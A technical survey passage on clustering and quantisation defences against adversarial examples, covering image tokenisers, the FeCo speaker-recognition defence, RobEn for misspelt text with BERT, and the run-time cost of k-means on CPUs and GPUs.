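Loughzali and colleagues also tested SymDNN's arrangement, in which the classifier receives an image rebuilt from codewords. They attacked four tokenisers on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and close-up images of skin. The attack could change each pixel by at most one grey level (2/255 on their scale from −1 to 1). The table gives the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a diseased image gets a higher score than a healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means the ranking is always wrong.

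| Tokeniser | Classifier on rebuilt image, no attack → attack with labels | Classifier on codewords, no attack → attack without labels |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGen VQ-16 | 0.945 → 0.005 | 0.863 → 0.836 |
| MedITok | 0.954 → 0.000 | 0.919 → 0.239 |
| UniTok | 0.946 → 0.000 | 0.907 → 0.721 |
| FSQ | 0.847 → 0.000 | 0.855 → 0.769 |

Attacking the classifiers directly, without a tokeniser, also gave an AUC of 0.00. Quantising and rebuilding the image therefore removed almost none of the attack's effect. The type of codebook made no difference here either, even though FSQ rounds each encoder output to fixed levels instead of using learned codewords.

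Classifiers that read the codewords directly did better under the attack with labels, with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.78, but that attack targeted the classifier on the rebuilt image. An attack with labels aimed at the codeword classifier would probably do much more damage, as AutoAttack did against UniTok. MedITok, which shares UniTok's design but was trained on medical images, had the highest AUC without an attack and by far the largest drop under the label-free attack, although other differences in training may have contributed.

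On this evidence, a codebook learned in advance does not remove adversarial noise. If an encoder comes before the codebook, the attacker can also target the encoder, which can turn a change of one grey level into a large movement between codewords.

### Making the encoder harder to move

Loughzali and colleagues tried six defences: adding noise to the pixels, adding noise at the quantisation step and then taking a majority vote, retraining the encoder, retraining the decoder, and two combinations. None fixed every failure, and several stopped working once the attacker targeted them. Only the majority vote has a formal guarantee.

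Bhagwatkar and colleagues had more success training the encoder adversarially. They trained it to give an attacked image the same vectors that the original encoder gives the clean image, and left the codebook and all later networks unchanged. The next table gives UniTok's accuracy with the original encoder and with encoders trained at three budgets. The attack is AutoAttack.

| Dataset | Attack | Original encoder | Trained at 4/255 | Trained at 8/255 | Trained at 16/255 |
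|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | None | 99.2% | 99.2% | 97.8% | 92.7% |
| | ε = 2/255 | 0.0% | 92.1% | 91.5% | 86.3% |
| | ε = 4/255 | 0.0% | 75.0% | 82.7% | 79.6% |
| Caltech101 | None | 85.7% | 81.2% | 77.4% | 65.3% |
| | ε = 2/255 | 0.0% | 56.9% | 63.5% | 57.5% |
| | ε = 4/255 | 0.0% | 22.4% | 43.9% | 44.6% |
| ImageNet | None | 67.3% | 66.9% | 58.3% | 42.3% |
| | ε = 2/255 | 0.0% | 31.9% | 40.3% | 32.1% |
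| | ε = 4/255 | 0.0% | 10.5% | 23.6% | 23.6% |

The improvement is large, but training the encoder at 8/255 lowers clean accuracy on ImageNet by 9 points, and training it at 16/255 lowers it by 25 points. The training also helps on other tasks. In a chatbot that uses UniTok, the encoder trained at 8/255 raised average accuracy on three sets of questions about images from 10.0% to 47.1% at ε = 2/255, but lowered clean accuracy from 66.9% to 59.1%.

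The label-free attack makes the retrained encoders look more robust than they are. Against TiTok encoders trained at 8/255 or more, it changed none of the 128 tokens on average. But AutoAttack at ε = 2/255 reduced the Imagenette accuracy of a classifier using the smaller of these encoders from 84.2% to 64.4%. AutoAttack must have changed tokens, because the classifier receives nothing else from the image.

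Quantisation could in principle help a robust encoder, since small remaining shifts in its output may leave the tokens unchanged. Bhagwatkar and colleagues did not measure this effect. They adapted their training method from earlier work on CLIP, which has no codebook, so the robustness may come entirely from the encoder.

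## Clustering speech frames and misspelt words

Speech and text might be easier to cluster than photographs, whose colours lie close together. Neighbouring moments of speech often sound nearly alike, and English words are a tiny share of the possible strings of letters. FeCo, a defence for speaker recognition, runs k-means on each recording, much as Essential Features does on each image. Robust Encodings, or RobEn, clusters words in advance, according to the misspellings an attacker could give them.

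### From a recording to a list of vectors

A speaker-recognition system decides whose voice is on a recording. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, describe the usual steps before the recognition model runs:

1. Cut the recording into short frames, about 100 per second, and compute a vector of acoustic features for each, such as the energy in several frequency bands.
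2. Add time derivatives, which measure how the features change between neighbouring frames.
3. Shift and rescale the features to reduce the influence of the microphone and the room.
4. Drop the frames that contain no speech.

FeCo, short for feature compression, can cluster the vectors after any of these steps, and scored best overall when applied after step 1. It sets the number of clusters, K, to a fixed fraction of the number of frames and starts k-means from randomly chosen frames. The K cluster means then replace the sequence. With a fraction of 0.2, a four-second recording of 400 frames becomes 80 vectors.

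The image defences replace every pixel with a codeword, so the picture keeps its layout. FeCo passes on each mean only once, so a sound that fills twenty frames may count no more than one that fills two. The sequence also loses its order, because the means come out in the order k-means happened to pick its starting frames. A variant called warped k-means keeps the frames in order.

A group contains only five frames on average. If the noise is independent between frames, averaging them makes it about 2.2 times weaker, a much smaller reduction than in an image, where a group may contain a thousand pixels. The attacker also changes the waveform rather than the vectors. Chen, Zhao and colleagues warn that a small change to the waveform can become a large change in the features. Image tokenisers have the same problem with their encoders.

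### FeCo without adversarial training

Chen, Zhao and colleagues first tested FeCo on a pretrained model with ten speakers and 1,000 recordings. The attackers could change each sample of the waveform by at most 0.002 (the L∞ budget) on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 66 steps in a 16-bit file. They did not know about the defences. The table also includes two simpler defences for comparison: rounding the waveform to a coarse grid and adding random noise to it.

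| Attack | No defence | Rounding | Added noise | FeCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 86.8% | 89.2% | 94.0% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 42.3% | 76.8% | 82.9% | 70.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 0% | 67.2% | 81.2% | 20.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner L2, lowest confidence | 6.5% | 86.8% | 89.1% | 91.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner L2, highest confidence | 0% | 49.9% | 78.5% | 42.0% |
| FAKEBOB | 19.8% | 91.3% | 95.4% | 85.5% |
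| Kenansville | 8.0% | 31.7% | 40.6% | 26.7% |

FAKEBOB estimates gradients from the model's scores for many noisy copies of the recording. Kenansville breaks the recording into components and rebuilds it from only some of them. FeCo preserves clean accuracy better than the two simpler defences. However, added noise protects better than FeCo against every attack except the Carlini–Wagner attack at its lowest confidence, where the perturbation is smallest.

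The results for FeCo's variants suggest that averaging contributes little. When FeCo ran after step 4, its groups contained ten frames on average, yet accuracy under PGD stayed below 1%. When it ran after step 1 but kept the frames in order, accuracy was 3.5% to 6.5%, depending on the number of PGD steps. Accuracy reached 12.7% to 20.8% only when FeCo ran after step 1 and lost the order of the frames.

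The model in this test ignores the order of its vectors when it pools them, so their order matters mainly because it affects the time derivatives. If FeCo runs after step 1, step 2 computes those derivatives from shuffled neighbours. Much of FeCo's protection therefore probably comes from scrambling the derivatives, although the version that kept the order also used more clusters, so the comparison isn't exact. Chen, Zhao and colleagues give a more general explanation, that a change early in the process also affects all the later features.

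Chen, Zhao and colleagues found that white-box attackers could evade FeCo by averaging gradients or using a higher confidence setting. Attacks that only query the model still had limited success, and the researchers attribute this to FeCo's randomness disrupting the search. They name a query attack that had broken random defences for images, but leave testing it to future work.

They also designed an attack specifically for FeCo. The attacker makes a recording that fools the undefended model, repeats each of its feature vectors about five times, and converts the result back into sound, expecting k-means to merge each set of copies into the original vector. k-means returned almost exactly the intended vectors, but in a different order, and the attack did less damage than gradient averaging. Guessing the order is infeasible if the starting frames are fully random, because even a one-second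 recording has more than 10¹⁰⁷ possible sets of starting frames.

### FeCo with adversarial training

FeCo did much better when combined with adversarial training. Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested this on AudioNet, a neural network that identifies 251 speakers, using 2,887 recordings. They trained one network without preprocessing and others with a defence in place. The white-box attacks on the random defences averaged 50 gradients per step.

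| Attack | Adversarial training alone | With rounding | With added noise | With FeCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.67% | 95.74% | 95.57% | 97.81% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 75.20% | 88.19% | 71.10% | 95.06% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 58.19% | 72.12% | 61.10% | 93.65% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 53.83% | 64.08% | 59.22% | 85.50% |
| FAKEBOB | 85.63% | 79.84% | 94.69% | 98.08% |
| Kenansville | 0.03% | 0.31% | 39.80% | 39.94% |

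Under Kenansville, clustering had no real advantage over added noise. Under PGD its advantage looked very large, but most of it disappeared when Chen, Zhao and colleagues tuned the attack on 1,000 of the recordings. With 275 gradients per step, 100 steps and a quarter of the original step size, accuracy with FeCo fell to 60.62%. Adversarial training alone kept 47.0% accuracy under the attack settings that worked best against it, so FeCo's lead shrank from about 32 points to 13.6.

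The remaining lead is about six standard errors, so chance doesn't explain it. A better attack might reduce it further, because the researchers tuned the settings mostly one at a time and their PGD did not use momentum, which Sitawarin and colleagues found essential against random image transformations.

The tuned attack needs 275 × 100 = 27,500 gradient computations per recording, compared with 100 for the network without FeCo. FeCo also forces the attacker to make a louder change, which is more useful than the delay. The Carlini–Wagner attack that fooled the network with FeCo almost every time used a perturbation with about a sixth of the voice's amplitude. With adversarial training alone, a perturbation with about a seventieth of the voice's amplitude fooled the network every time.

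Chen, Zhao and colleagues suggest that FeCo's randomness works like extra training data, because the network trains on many versions of each recording. Training a network with FeCo and testing it without FeCo would help to check this. Their result differs from that of Gao and colleagues, who found that further training on randomly transformed images made attacks succeed more often. The evidence for FeCo comes mainly from its designers. *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) tested quantisation, compression, median smoothing, added noise and a generative network, but not FeCo.

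### Words that share a misspelling

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) defends text classifiers against deliberate typos. The attacker may make one edit to each word, by inserting, deleting or replacing a letter or by swapping two neighbouring letters. The first and last letters must stay the same, which helps people read the result.

These rules allow 78 versions of "the", 182 of "movie", 78 of "was" and 390 of "miserable", including the correct spellings. The sentence "the movie was miserable" therefore has 78 × 182 × 78 × 390 = 431,842,320 versions. The film reviews in the tests average about 10⁹⁷ versions each.

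RobEn replaces every word with a code before the classifier runs:

1. Take the 100,000 most frequent English words and link any two that could turn into the same string.
2. Group linked words into clusters, and use the most frequent word in each cluster as its code.
3. If a string is not in the vocabulary, give it the code of the most frequent word it could be a misspelling of.
4. If it could not be a misspelling of any word, replace it with a placeholder.

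The classifier then trains on the coded text as usual. The codes don't depend on the task, so the defender can reuse them for any number of classifiers.

In a vocabulary of three words, "at", "abet" and "about", an attacker can turn both "at" and "abet" into "aet", and both "abet" and "about" into "abot". This links "abet" to each of the other two words. "At" and "about" have no misspelling in common, but putting all linked words into one cluster would still merge them, because both are linked to "abet".

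### Stability and fidelity

A code is stable if a word keeps it however the attacker misspells the word. It has fidelity if the classifier can still tell different words apart. This is the same conflict as between separability and representativity in pixel codebooks, and Jones and colleagues express it as two costs:

S = Σ ρ(w) · n(w)

F = Σ ρ(w) · ‖v(w) − μ(w)‖²

Here ρ(w) is the word's frequency and n(w) is the number of different codes the attacker can give it. The vector v(w) has a 1 in the word's own position and 0s elsewhere, and μ(w) is the frequency-weighted mean of the vectors in its cluster. F is therefore the k-means objective J with more weight on common words. The aim is to minimise γF + (1 − γ)S, where γ is between 0 and 1.

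Suppose "at" makes up 60% of the words in use, "about" 39% and "abet" 1%. The costs below use γ = 0.3, as in the experiments.

| Clusters | S | F | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| {at, abet, about} | 1.00 | 0.488 | 0.846 |
| {at}, {abet, about} | 1.01 | 0.020 | 0.713 |
| {at}, {abet}, {about} | 1.02 | 0 | 0.714 |

The second option is best. An attacker cannot change the code of "at" or "about", because their shared misspellings go to the more frequent word. "Abet" can become either "about" or "at", but the word is rare. The drawback is that the classifier always receives "about" where the writer used "abet".

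To find such clusters, Jones and colleagues start with each word in its own cluster and repeatedly merge the two linked clusters whose merger lowers the combined objective the most, stopping when no merger lowers it. If γ is 0, only stability counts, and all words connected by a chain of links end up in one cluster. If γ is 1, every word stays separate.

RobEn links words based on what the attacker can do, whereas k-means on pixels groups values by distance and does not control the gaps between groups. RobEn's strictest rule, which links every two inputs that an attacker could make identical, would probably not work on CIFAR-10. The dataset's 4 million colours are so close together that nearly all of them would end up in one cluster.

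### Accuracy on six language tasks

Jones and colleagues tested RobEn with BERT, a pretrained language model, on six tasks from GLUE, a standard benchmark. The model decides whether a film review is positive (SST-2), whether two texts mean the same thing (MRPC and QQP), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI and RTE), or whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI).

The main baseline, from *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019), was a neural network that corrects typos before BERT runs. The attack on the corrector searched only a few misspellings of each word, so the corrector's true robust accuracy may be lower than the table shows. RobEn's robust accuracy covers every permitted misspelling.

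| Task | Typo-corrector, clean | Typo-corrector, under search attack | RobEn, clean | RobEn, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 89.6% | 53.2% | 83.1% | 80.7% |
| MRPC | 80.9% | 30.1% | 83.8% | 80.9% |
| QQP | 87.6% | 52.0% | 85.0% | 81.4% |
| MNLI | 75.9% | 23.0% | 69.1% | 62.8% |
| QNLI | 80.5% | 32.3% | 76.6% | 71.9% |
| RTE | 54.9% | 21.3% | 59.2% | 49.8% |
| Average | 78.2% | 35.3% | 76.1% | 71.3% |

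RobEn's average is 36 points higher, even though its figure is for the worst case. But the RTE result means little, because that task has two possible answers and guessing would give about 50%. BERT without a defence averaged 86.2% on clean text and 6.6% under the search attack. Training it on randomly misspelt copies as well raised its average under attack only to 12.2%, another sign that training on random errors does little against errors chosen by an attacker.

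The corrector was designed for attackers who change at most two words per sentence. Against a single typo, it kept 75.0% accuracy on SST-2, less than the 80.7% RobEn kept when every word could contain a typo. Pruthi and colleagues observed that better word recognition does not always make a classifier more robust.

Using γ = 0.3 instead of merging all connected words raised average clean accuracy from 72.7% to 76.1% and worst-case accuracy from 70.0% to 71.3%. On SST-2, raising γ steadily widened the gap between clean and worst-case accuracy. Worst-case accuracy first rose, because the classifier could distinguish more words, and then fell as the attacker gained more codes to choose from.

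Merging all connected words works better if the attacker can only rearrange a word's inner letters. "Form" and "from" share a code, but a chain of rearrangements cannot reach a word with different letters, so the clusters stay small. The attacker can never change a word's code, so average accuracy is the same on clean and worst-case inputs, at 81.4%. A search attack using these rearrangements reduced the accuracy of BERT without a defence to 15.7%.

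### Checking every misspelling

RobEn's worst-case figures come from the same kind of check that Chen, Wu and colleagues used to certify MNIST images. The defender lists all permitted misspellings of each word and records the codes they receive. Because RobEn codes each word separately, the number of coded sentences an attacker can produce is the product of the number of codes possible for each word.

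Suppose two words in a ten-word sentence can each receive two codes, one can receive three, and the others only one. The classifier can then receive only 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 different inputs, even if the sentence can be misspelt in billions of ways. If it labels all twelve correctly, no permitted attack can succeed, and any error corresponds to a successful attack. Testing every possible input for each sentence therefore gives the exact robust accuracy rather than a bound.

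This check needs a finite set of perturbations, but it is practical only if most of them lead to the same few codes. The possible changes to an 8-bit image within an L∞ budget are also finite, but far too numerous to test. The median MNIST image could still produce 2⁴⁷ different inputs at ε = 0.3, whereas most sentences in SST-2 and RTE produce fewer than nine with RobEn.

On average across the six tasks, 45.9% of test examples have only one possible coded version. The share ranges from 25% on RTE to 66% on SST-2. Jones and colleagues did not evaluate the 0.009% of examples with more than 10,000 versions and counted them as errors, which can lower the reported accuracy by at most 0.009 percentage points.

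The same check would not work for the typo-corrector. Its correction of one word can depend on the words around it, so the defender would have to test combinations of misspellings across the whole sentence. RobEn avoids this by ignoring context, but it loses information that would help identify the intended word.

The defender can also use the check to assess weaker attackers, just by leaving out the sentences with too many altered words. On every task, an attacker who could misspell only four words did as much damage as one who could misspell every word.

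### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only one edit per word. "Mizzerable" is two edits away from "miserable", so RobEn would probably replace it with the placeholder, and the classifier would lose the word that expressed the reviewer's opinion of the film. An attacker could also evade the guarantee by changing a first or last letter, adding or removing spaces, or using a symbol that resembles a letter. Jones and colleagues say their approach extends easily to synonyms, but that inserted sentences and changes of word order are harder to cover.

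Permitted edits can change what a sentence means. Swapping two letters turns "causal" into "casual", and a reader may think the new word was intended, but robust accuracy is still measured against the original label. If RobEn gives both words the same code, the classifier can't distinguish a causal link from a casual one, even in text nobody has attacked, but giving them different codes lets an attacker switch between them.

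Merging words also lowers accuracy on ordinary text. With RobEn, BERT's clean accuracy is 10.1 points lower on average than without a defence, and 15.5 points lower on MNLI. The worst permitted typos lower accuracy by only another 4.8 points on average, so most of the loss occurs before any attack.

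## What clustering costs at run time

RobEn looks up most words' codes in a list prepared in advance, so it adds very little to a classifier's running time. A defence that runs k-means on every input has to compute new codewords each time, and k-means has long been considered slow. Celebi (2009), in *Fast Color Quantization Using Weighted Sort-Means Clustering*, wrote that k-means was not well respected as a way to reduce the colours in an image because it needed so much computation. Whether it is too slow for a defence depends on how large the classifier is and how often the defender has to repeat the clustering.

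### Counting the operations

In each round, k-means compares all n points with all k centres. Each comparison adds up d squared differences, one for each value in a point. Over i rounds, this makes

n · k · i distances, each with d terms

Each term takes three operations: a subtraction, a multiplication and an addition to the running total. Moving the centres takes only about n · d additions per round, so the calculations below leave it out.

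Take a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the usual input size for the ResNet-50 network. It has 50,176 pixels with three values each. With 16 centres and 20 rounds, k-means needs

50,176 × 16 × 20 × 3 × 3 = 0.14 billion

operations. ResNet-50 takes about 8 billion to classify the photograph (roughly 4 billion multiplications and as many additions), so clustering adds just under 2%.

Clustering overlapping patches takes much more work than clustering pixels. swRD clusters every overlapping 4 × 4 patch, which gives 221 × 221 = 48,841 points. That is slightly fewer than the number of pixels, but each point has 48 values instead of three. With 25 centres and 20 rounds, the total is 3.5 billion operations, or 44% of a ResNet-50 pass. If the patches don't overlap, there are only 3,136, and the total falls to 0.23 billion.

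If the codebook of colours is fixed, the defender can compute the nearest codeword for every possible colour in advance. There are 16.8 million 8-bit colours, so a table for up to 256 codewords takes up 16.8 megabytes. The defender fills the table once, which takes about as much computation as classifying five photographs. Each new photograph then needs one lookup per pixel. Without the table, comparing every pixel with 300 codewords would take 0.14 billion operations, about the same as running k-means with 16 centres for 20 rounds.

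A lookup table is impractical for patches, because storing two bytes for every possible grey 2 × 2 patch would take 8.6 gigabytes. SymDNN therefore has to search its codebook for every patch, even though the codebook never changes. Comparing each patch with all 2,048 codewords would take 0.92 billion operations per photograph.

The table below gives these calculated costs for one photograph, along with those of two other defences. All the k-means rows assume 20 rounds.

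| Method | Operations | Share of a ResNet-50 pass |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed colours, lookup table | 50,176 lookups | below 0.001% |
| RandDisc, 5 codewords, no k-means rounds | 2.3 million | 0.03% |
| k-means on pixels, 16 centres | 0.14 billion | 1.8% |
| SymDNN, 2,048 codewords, full search | 0.92 billion | 12% |
| GK-means, 128 centres | 1.2 billion | 14% |
| k-means on overlapping 4 × 4 patches, 25 centres | 3.5 billion | 44% |

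Good software can lower these figures. Yang, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Flash-KMeans*, describe the usual way to rearrange the distance:

‖x − c‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖c‖² − 2x·c

For a given point, ‖x‖² is the same for every centre, so it doesn't affect which centre is nearest. The remaining work is mainly computing x·c, which takes two operations per value instead of three. This reduces the work for the overlapping patches to 2.3 billion operations. The comparison also becomes the same arithmetic as a network layer with 25 filters of 4 × 4 pixels, which hardware built for neural networks can do quickly.

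The shares also depend on the classifier. Dong and Mao tested swRD on CIFAR-10 images, each of which has only 841 overlapping 4 × 4 patches. Clustering one image's patches with the same settings takes 0.06 billion operations, about 5% of what their ResNet-18 needs. In front of a ResNet-20, a much smaller network despite its higher number, the same clustering would add about 74%.

### Why the delay can be longer than the count suggests

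The rounds of k-means must run one after another, because each needs the centres from the round before. This makes k-means poorly suited to a graphics processor (GPU), which does thousands of calculations at once but takes a few microseconds to start each new step. In the standard implementation that Yang and colleagues describe, each round has four steps: compute the distances, find the nearest centres, add up the points in each group, and divide by the number of points. Twenty rounds therefore require the GPU to start 80 steps.

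Suppose the GPU takes 5 microseconds to start each step and does 50 trillion operations per second. Clustering the photograph's pixels with 16 centres then takes 3 microseconds of arithmetic and 400 microseconds to start the steps. ResNet-50 has about 50 layers that must run in order, so starting them takes at least 250 microseconds. For a single photograph, k-means could therefore double the delay while adding less than 2% to the number of operations.

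Processing many photographs together spreads this overhead. A network can easily process a batch because it applies the same parameters to every image. But k-means needs separate centres for each image, so a library that accepts only one set of points has to run once per image. The images may also need different numbers of rounds, and a batch finishes only when its slowest image does. Feng and colleagues avoid this by always running 20 rounds.

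Memory can cause further delays. In an example from Yang and colleagues, with 32 sets of 65,536 points, 1,024 centres and 128 values per point, computing the distances took 2.6 milliseconds, but writing them to memory and reading them back took about 23. Adding up each group was also slow, because many parts of the chip tried to update the same centre at once and had to wait for each other. On an H200, one of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, this step moved 50 gigabytes per second, about 1% of what the chip's memory can deliver. Images are likely to have the same problem, since 16 centres for 50,176 pixels means an average of more than 3,000 pixels per centre.

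Some defenders would run k-means on the CPU and only the classifier on the GPU. Sending a photograph between them is quick because it takes up only 150 kilobytes. The CPU's slower speed causes a larger delay. At 10 billion operations per second, it takes 14 milliseconds to run k-means on the pixels and about 350 milliseconds on the overlapping patches, leaving the GPU idle during that time.

### Measured times

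Few researchers who propose clustering defences have published running times. Dong and Mao say that swRD is computationally simpler than earlier methods for removing adversarial noise, but give no timings. Zhang and Liang call RandDisc computationally efficient, and the operation count supports this.

Jalalpour and colleagues compared the computing time of their two GK-means methods with that of their variant without k-means and described a trade-off between speed and accuracy.

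Counting operations gives an estimate of how much computation fast GK-means saves by finding its centres on a thumbnail. If the thumbnail has 32 × 32 pixels, the size that Feng and colleagues later used, each of the 20 rounds processes 1,024 pixels instead of 50,176, or 49 times fewer. Every pixel of the full photograph still has to be compared with the final centres once, so the fast version needs about 14 times fewer operations overall, whatever the number of centres. With 128 centres, the number of operations for clustering falls from the equivalent of 14% of a ResNet-50 pass to 1%.

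Dey and colleagues report that SymDNN takes 0.5 milliseconds to find the codewords and rebuild an image from 2 × 2 patches, with a peak memory load of 44 Mb. They don't name the device they used. For a CIFAR-10 image, a full search of the codebook takes 19 million operations, so finishing in 0.5 milliseconds requires about 38 billion operations per second. A simple microcontroller running 200 million operations per second would take nearly 100 milliseconds. A 224 × 224 photograph would require 1.8 trillion operations per second, which suggests that the measurement used either a small image or a powerful processor. An index that skips most of the codewords would reduce all of these figures.

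Clustering sound takes much less computation than clustering photographs. FeCo reduces the 400 frames in four seconds of speech to 80 vectors. With 30 features per frame and 20 rounds, k-means takes about 58 million operations to do this. The speaker-recognition network then receives a fifth as many vectors, so FeCo could save more computation than it uses if the network's computation grows with the number of vectors.

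### Repeating the clustering

RandDisc's clustering takes little compute, but its guarantee requires a majority vote over repeated runs of the network. The example of 576 runs for 1,000 classes would take 4.6 trillion operations with ResNet-50, nearly all of them from rerunning the network. The number of runs grows with the inverse square of δ, the amount by which an image satisfies the condition for the guarantee, so halving δ from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the number from 576 to 2,303. A GPU can process many of these runs together, which shortens the delay but doesn't reduce the total number of operations.

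Defences such as swRD also need a new codebook for every vote. One vote on a 224 × 224 photograph would then take 11.5 billion operations instead of 8 billion.

Adversarial training repeats the clustering far more often. Feng and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network for 38 passes through the training data, using an attack with seven steps. Because the attack has to run the defence at every step, this makes

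50,000 images × 38 passes × 7 steps = 13.3 million clusterings

plus another 1.9 million when the network learns from the finished perturbations. With 50 centres, one clustering takes about 9 million operations, less than 0.1% of a forward pass through the large network they used. But if the software clusters one image at a time and takes a millisecond for each, the 13.3 million clusterings take 3.7 hours. At ten milliseconds each, they take a day and a half. Feng and colleagues also kept training time in mind when they designed the blur, and chose the Sobel edge filter over a more elaborate one partly because it is faster.

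The computation needed to test a defence affects how far its results can be trusted. Feng and colleagues kept their Square Attack test small for efficiency, but it still took up to half a million clusterings for each network and type of budget. Using all 10,000 test images and ten times as many queries per image would take up to 100 million clusterings, or 28 hours at a millisecond each.

Zhang and Liang averaged 100 gradients at each step of their attack on RandDisc, which multiplied the computation by another factor of 100. They chose 100 as a compromise between the attack's strength and the computing power they had, and found that each additional gradient helped less than the one before. The same computation would have allowed ten times as many steps with ten gradients each, which would probably have been a better test.

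A slow defence can look more robust than it is because its designers lacked the computing time to test it against a strong attack. An attacker who only wants to fool the classifier on one important image can devote much more computing time to that image.

### Cheaper ways to find the codewords

Thumbnails save a lot of computation and also reduce random noise, but they blur small details. When a 224 × 224 photograph shrinks to 32 × 32, a red line three pixels wide on a white background turns pink, so the codebook may contain pink but no red. On CIFAR-10, a 32 × 32 thumbnail saves no computation because the images are already that size.

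The method of shrinking the image also affects security. If the software kept only one of the 49 pixels in each block, an attacker could control the whole codebook by changing 2% of the pixels. Feng and colleagues average over each block, so an attacker has to change many more pixels to have the same effect.

Mini-batch k-means uses a small random sample of the points in each round. *GEM-KMeans* (2026), which presents another GPU method, lists mini-batch k-means among the established ways to speed up k-means. With samples of 1,000 pixels, 20 rounds take about as much computation as with a thumbnail. However, the sampled pixels keep their full noise, and each group contains only about 60 of them. Noise of 8 grey levels then moves a group's mean by about 1 level, compared with 0.14 when k-means uses every pixel. A colour that covers 20 pixels of the photograph would be missing from most samples.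 The sampling also makes the defence random, so evaluators may have to average gradients.

Running fewer rounds reduces the computation in proportion, but leaves the centres closer to where they started. RandDisc skips the rounds entirely. *Fast Color Quantization Using MacQueens K Means Algorithm* (2020), a thesis aimed at hardware with limited resources, uses MacQueen's version of k-means, which moves a centre as soon as it receives a new pixel instead of waiting for the end of the round. The thesis combines this with starting colours that are far apart and a fixed sampling pattern, so the same image always gives the same result. Evaluators of a defence that used this method therefore wouldn't need gradient averaging.

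Hierarchical methods are an alternative to k-means that typically build the groups by repeated splitting or merging. They are generally faster but change the colours more, according to *Color quantization using an accelerated Jancey k-means clustering algorithm* (Bounds, Celebi and Maxwell, 2024). Larger colour errors would probably lower a defended classifier's clean accuracy.

Some shortcuts give exactly the same result as ordinary k-means. If a pixel is 5 levels from its centre, and that centre is 40 levels from another, the pixel must be at least 35 levels from the other centre, so the program can skip that comparison. It can also merge pixels of the same colour and count them together. Celebi (2011) tested fast, exact variants of k-means in *Improving the Performance of K-Means for Color Quantization*. Bounds and colleagues now describe ordinary k-means as effective and efficient for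 reducing colours.

These savings may be smaller for a defence than for ordinary image processing. Random noise gives neighbouring pixels slightly different colours, which leaves fewer identical pixels to merge. Yang and colleagues also warn that methods with fewer operations often run no faster on GPUs, because moving data takes most of the time.

### k-means on modern GPUs

Flash-KMeans speeds up the algorithm without changing the result. The program processes the centres in small groups and keeps only the nearest one so far for each point, so it doesn't have to store all the distances. In the standard version, a pixel with 16 centres needs 36 memory transfers per round: three colour values read, 16 distances written and read back, and one result written. Without the stored distances, it needs four. For patches of 48 values with 25 centres, the saving is only about half, because much of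 the traffic comes from reading the patches.

The program also sorts the points by group before adding them up, so each part of the chip can total a run of points from the same group and update that group's centre once. If each part processes 256 pixels at a time, a 224 × 224 photograph needs at most about 640 updates per round instead of 150,528.

In tests on an H200 GPU, Flash-KMeans was up to 17.9 times as fast as the best alternative, up to 33 times as fast as NVIDIA's cuML library, and over 200 times as fast as FAISS, a widely used library for similarity search. Most of these tests, including one with 8 million points, used far more points than an image has. For small jobs, where starting each step takes most of the time, the speed-up reached 15.3 times when the GPU processed 32 sets of points together. That test is the closest match to a defence that handles many images at once, but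 Yang and colleagues did not test any defence.

GPU software often tunes its settings to the exact size of a job, and a new size can trigger the tuning again. This could delay Essential Features, which uses a different number of centres for each image. Flash-KMeans also reduces this delay. For the largest jobs, trying all the settings took more than 325 seconds, while Flash-KMeans estimated good ones in under 2.5 seconds. The resulting programs were less than 0.3% slower than those tuned by the full search.

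Fast clustering also weakens the argument by Dey and colleagues that SymDNN is hard to approximate because building its codebook takes so much computation. They used FAISS and had 5.6 billion patches from ImageNet. One round of clustering that many patches with 2,048 codewords takes about 140 trillion operations, or 14 seconds at 10 trillion per second. Flash-KMeans completed a round that needs about 90 times as many operations, with one billion points of 128 values and 32,768 centres, in 41.4 seconds. An attacker with a modern GPU could therefore learn a similar codebook, even without a copy of the defender's.

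### Compared with other defences

Adversarial training changes only the network's parameters, so it adds no computation when classifying an image. The extra computation happens during training. The seven-step attack that Feng and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 adds 13.3 million gradient computations. Each takes about as long as three forward passes, so the total is equivalent to classifying 40 million images. A preprocessing step that adds 10% to every forward pass would add as much computation after 400 million images. Essential Features adds computation both during training and at run time, because it relies on adversarial training as well as preprocessing.

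Dey and colleagues object that adversarially trained networks are too large for embedded devices. They give the sizes of two such networks as 705 Mb and 291 Mb, compared with 1 Mb for an ordinary ResNet-18. The 1 Mb figure is probably a mistake, because a ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, which take up about 45 megabytes at four bytes each. One megabyte is about the size of the ResNet-20 used in their experiments.

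The comparison also mixes adversarial training with network size, which are separate choices because a defender can adversarially train a network of any size. Dong and Mao compared swRD with adversarially trained ResNet-18s, which need exactly as much memory and time to run as an ordinary ResNet-18. Larger networks tend to be more robust, so the size objection is partly valid for a defender who wants the highest robust accuracy. But a defender who can handle the 44% extra computation of patch clustering could instead use it for a larger adversarially trained network.

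Defences that clean the image with a neural network usually take more computation than clustering pixels. Dey and colleagues compared SymDNN with defences including NRP and Defense-GAN. NRP passes each image through a network with 16.5 million parameters. Defense-GAN searches for a generated image that resembles the input, which takes many passes through the generator.

Diffusion-based purification is typically even slower. The defender adds noise to the image, then uses a trained network to remove it in small steps. If the process takes 100 steps and each requires as many operations as one ResNet-50 pass, purifying one photograph takes 800 billion operations. That is more than 200 times as many as k-means on overlapping patches and over 5,000 times as many as k-means on pixels with 16 centres. Newer samplers use fewer steps, but even ten would require more operations than any single clustering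 in the table above.

### When clustering is too slow

Clustering with a fixed colour codebook is fast enough to deploy, and there is little reason to think k-means on pixels is too slow when the classifier is large and the software processes images in batches. Yang and colleagues point out that some language and video models already run k-means repeatedly while producing their output, so a practical system can cluster each new input.

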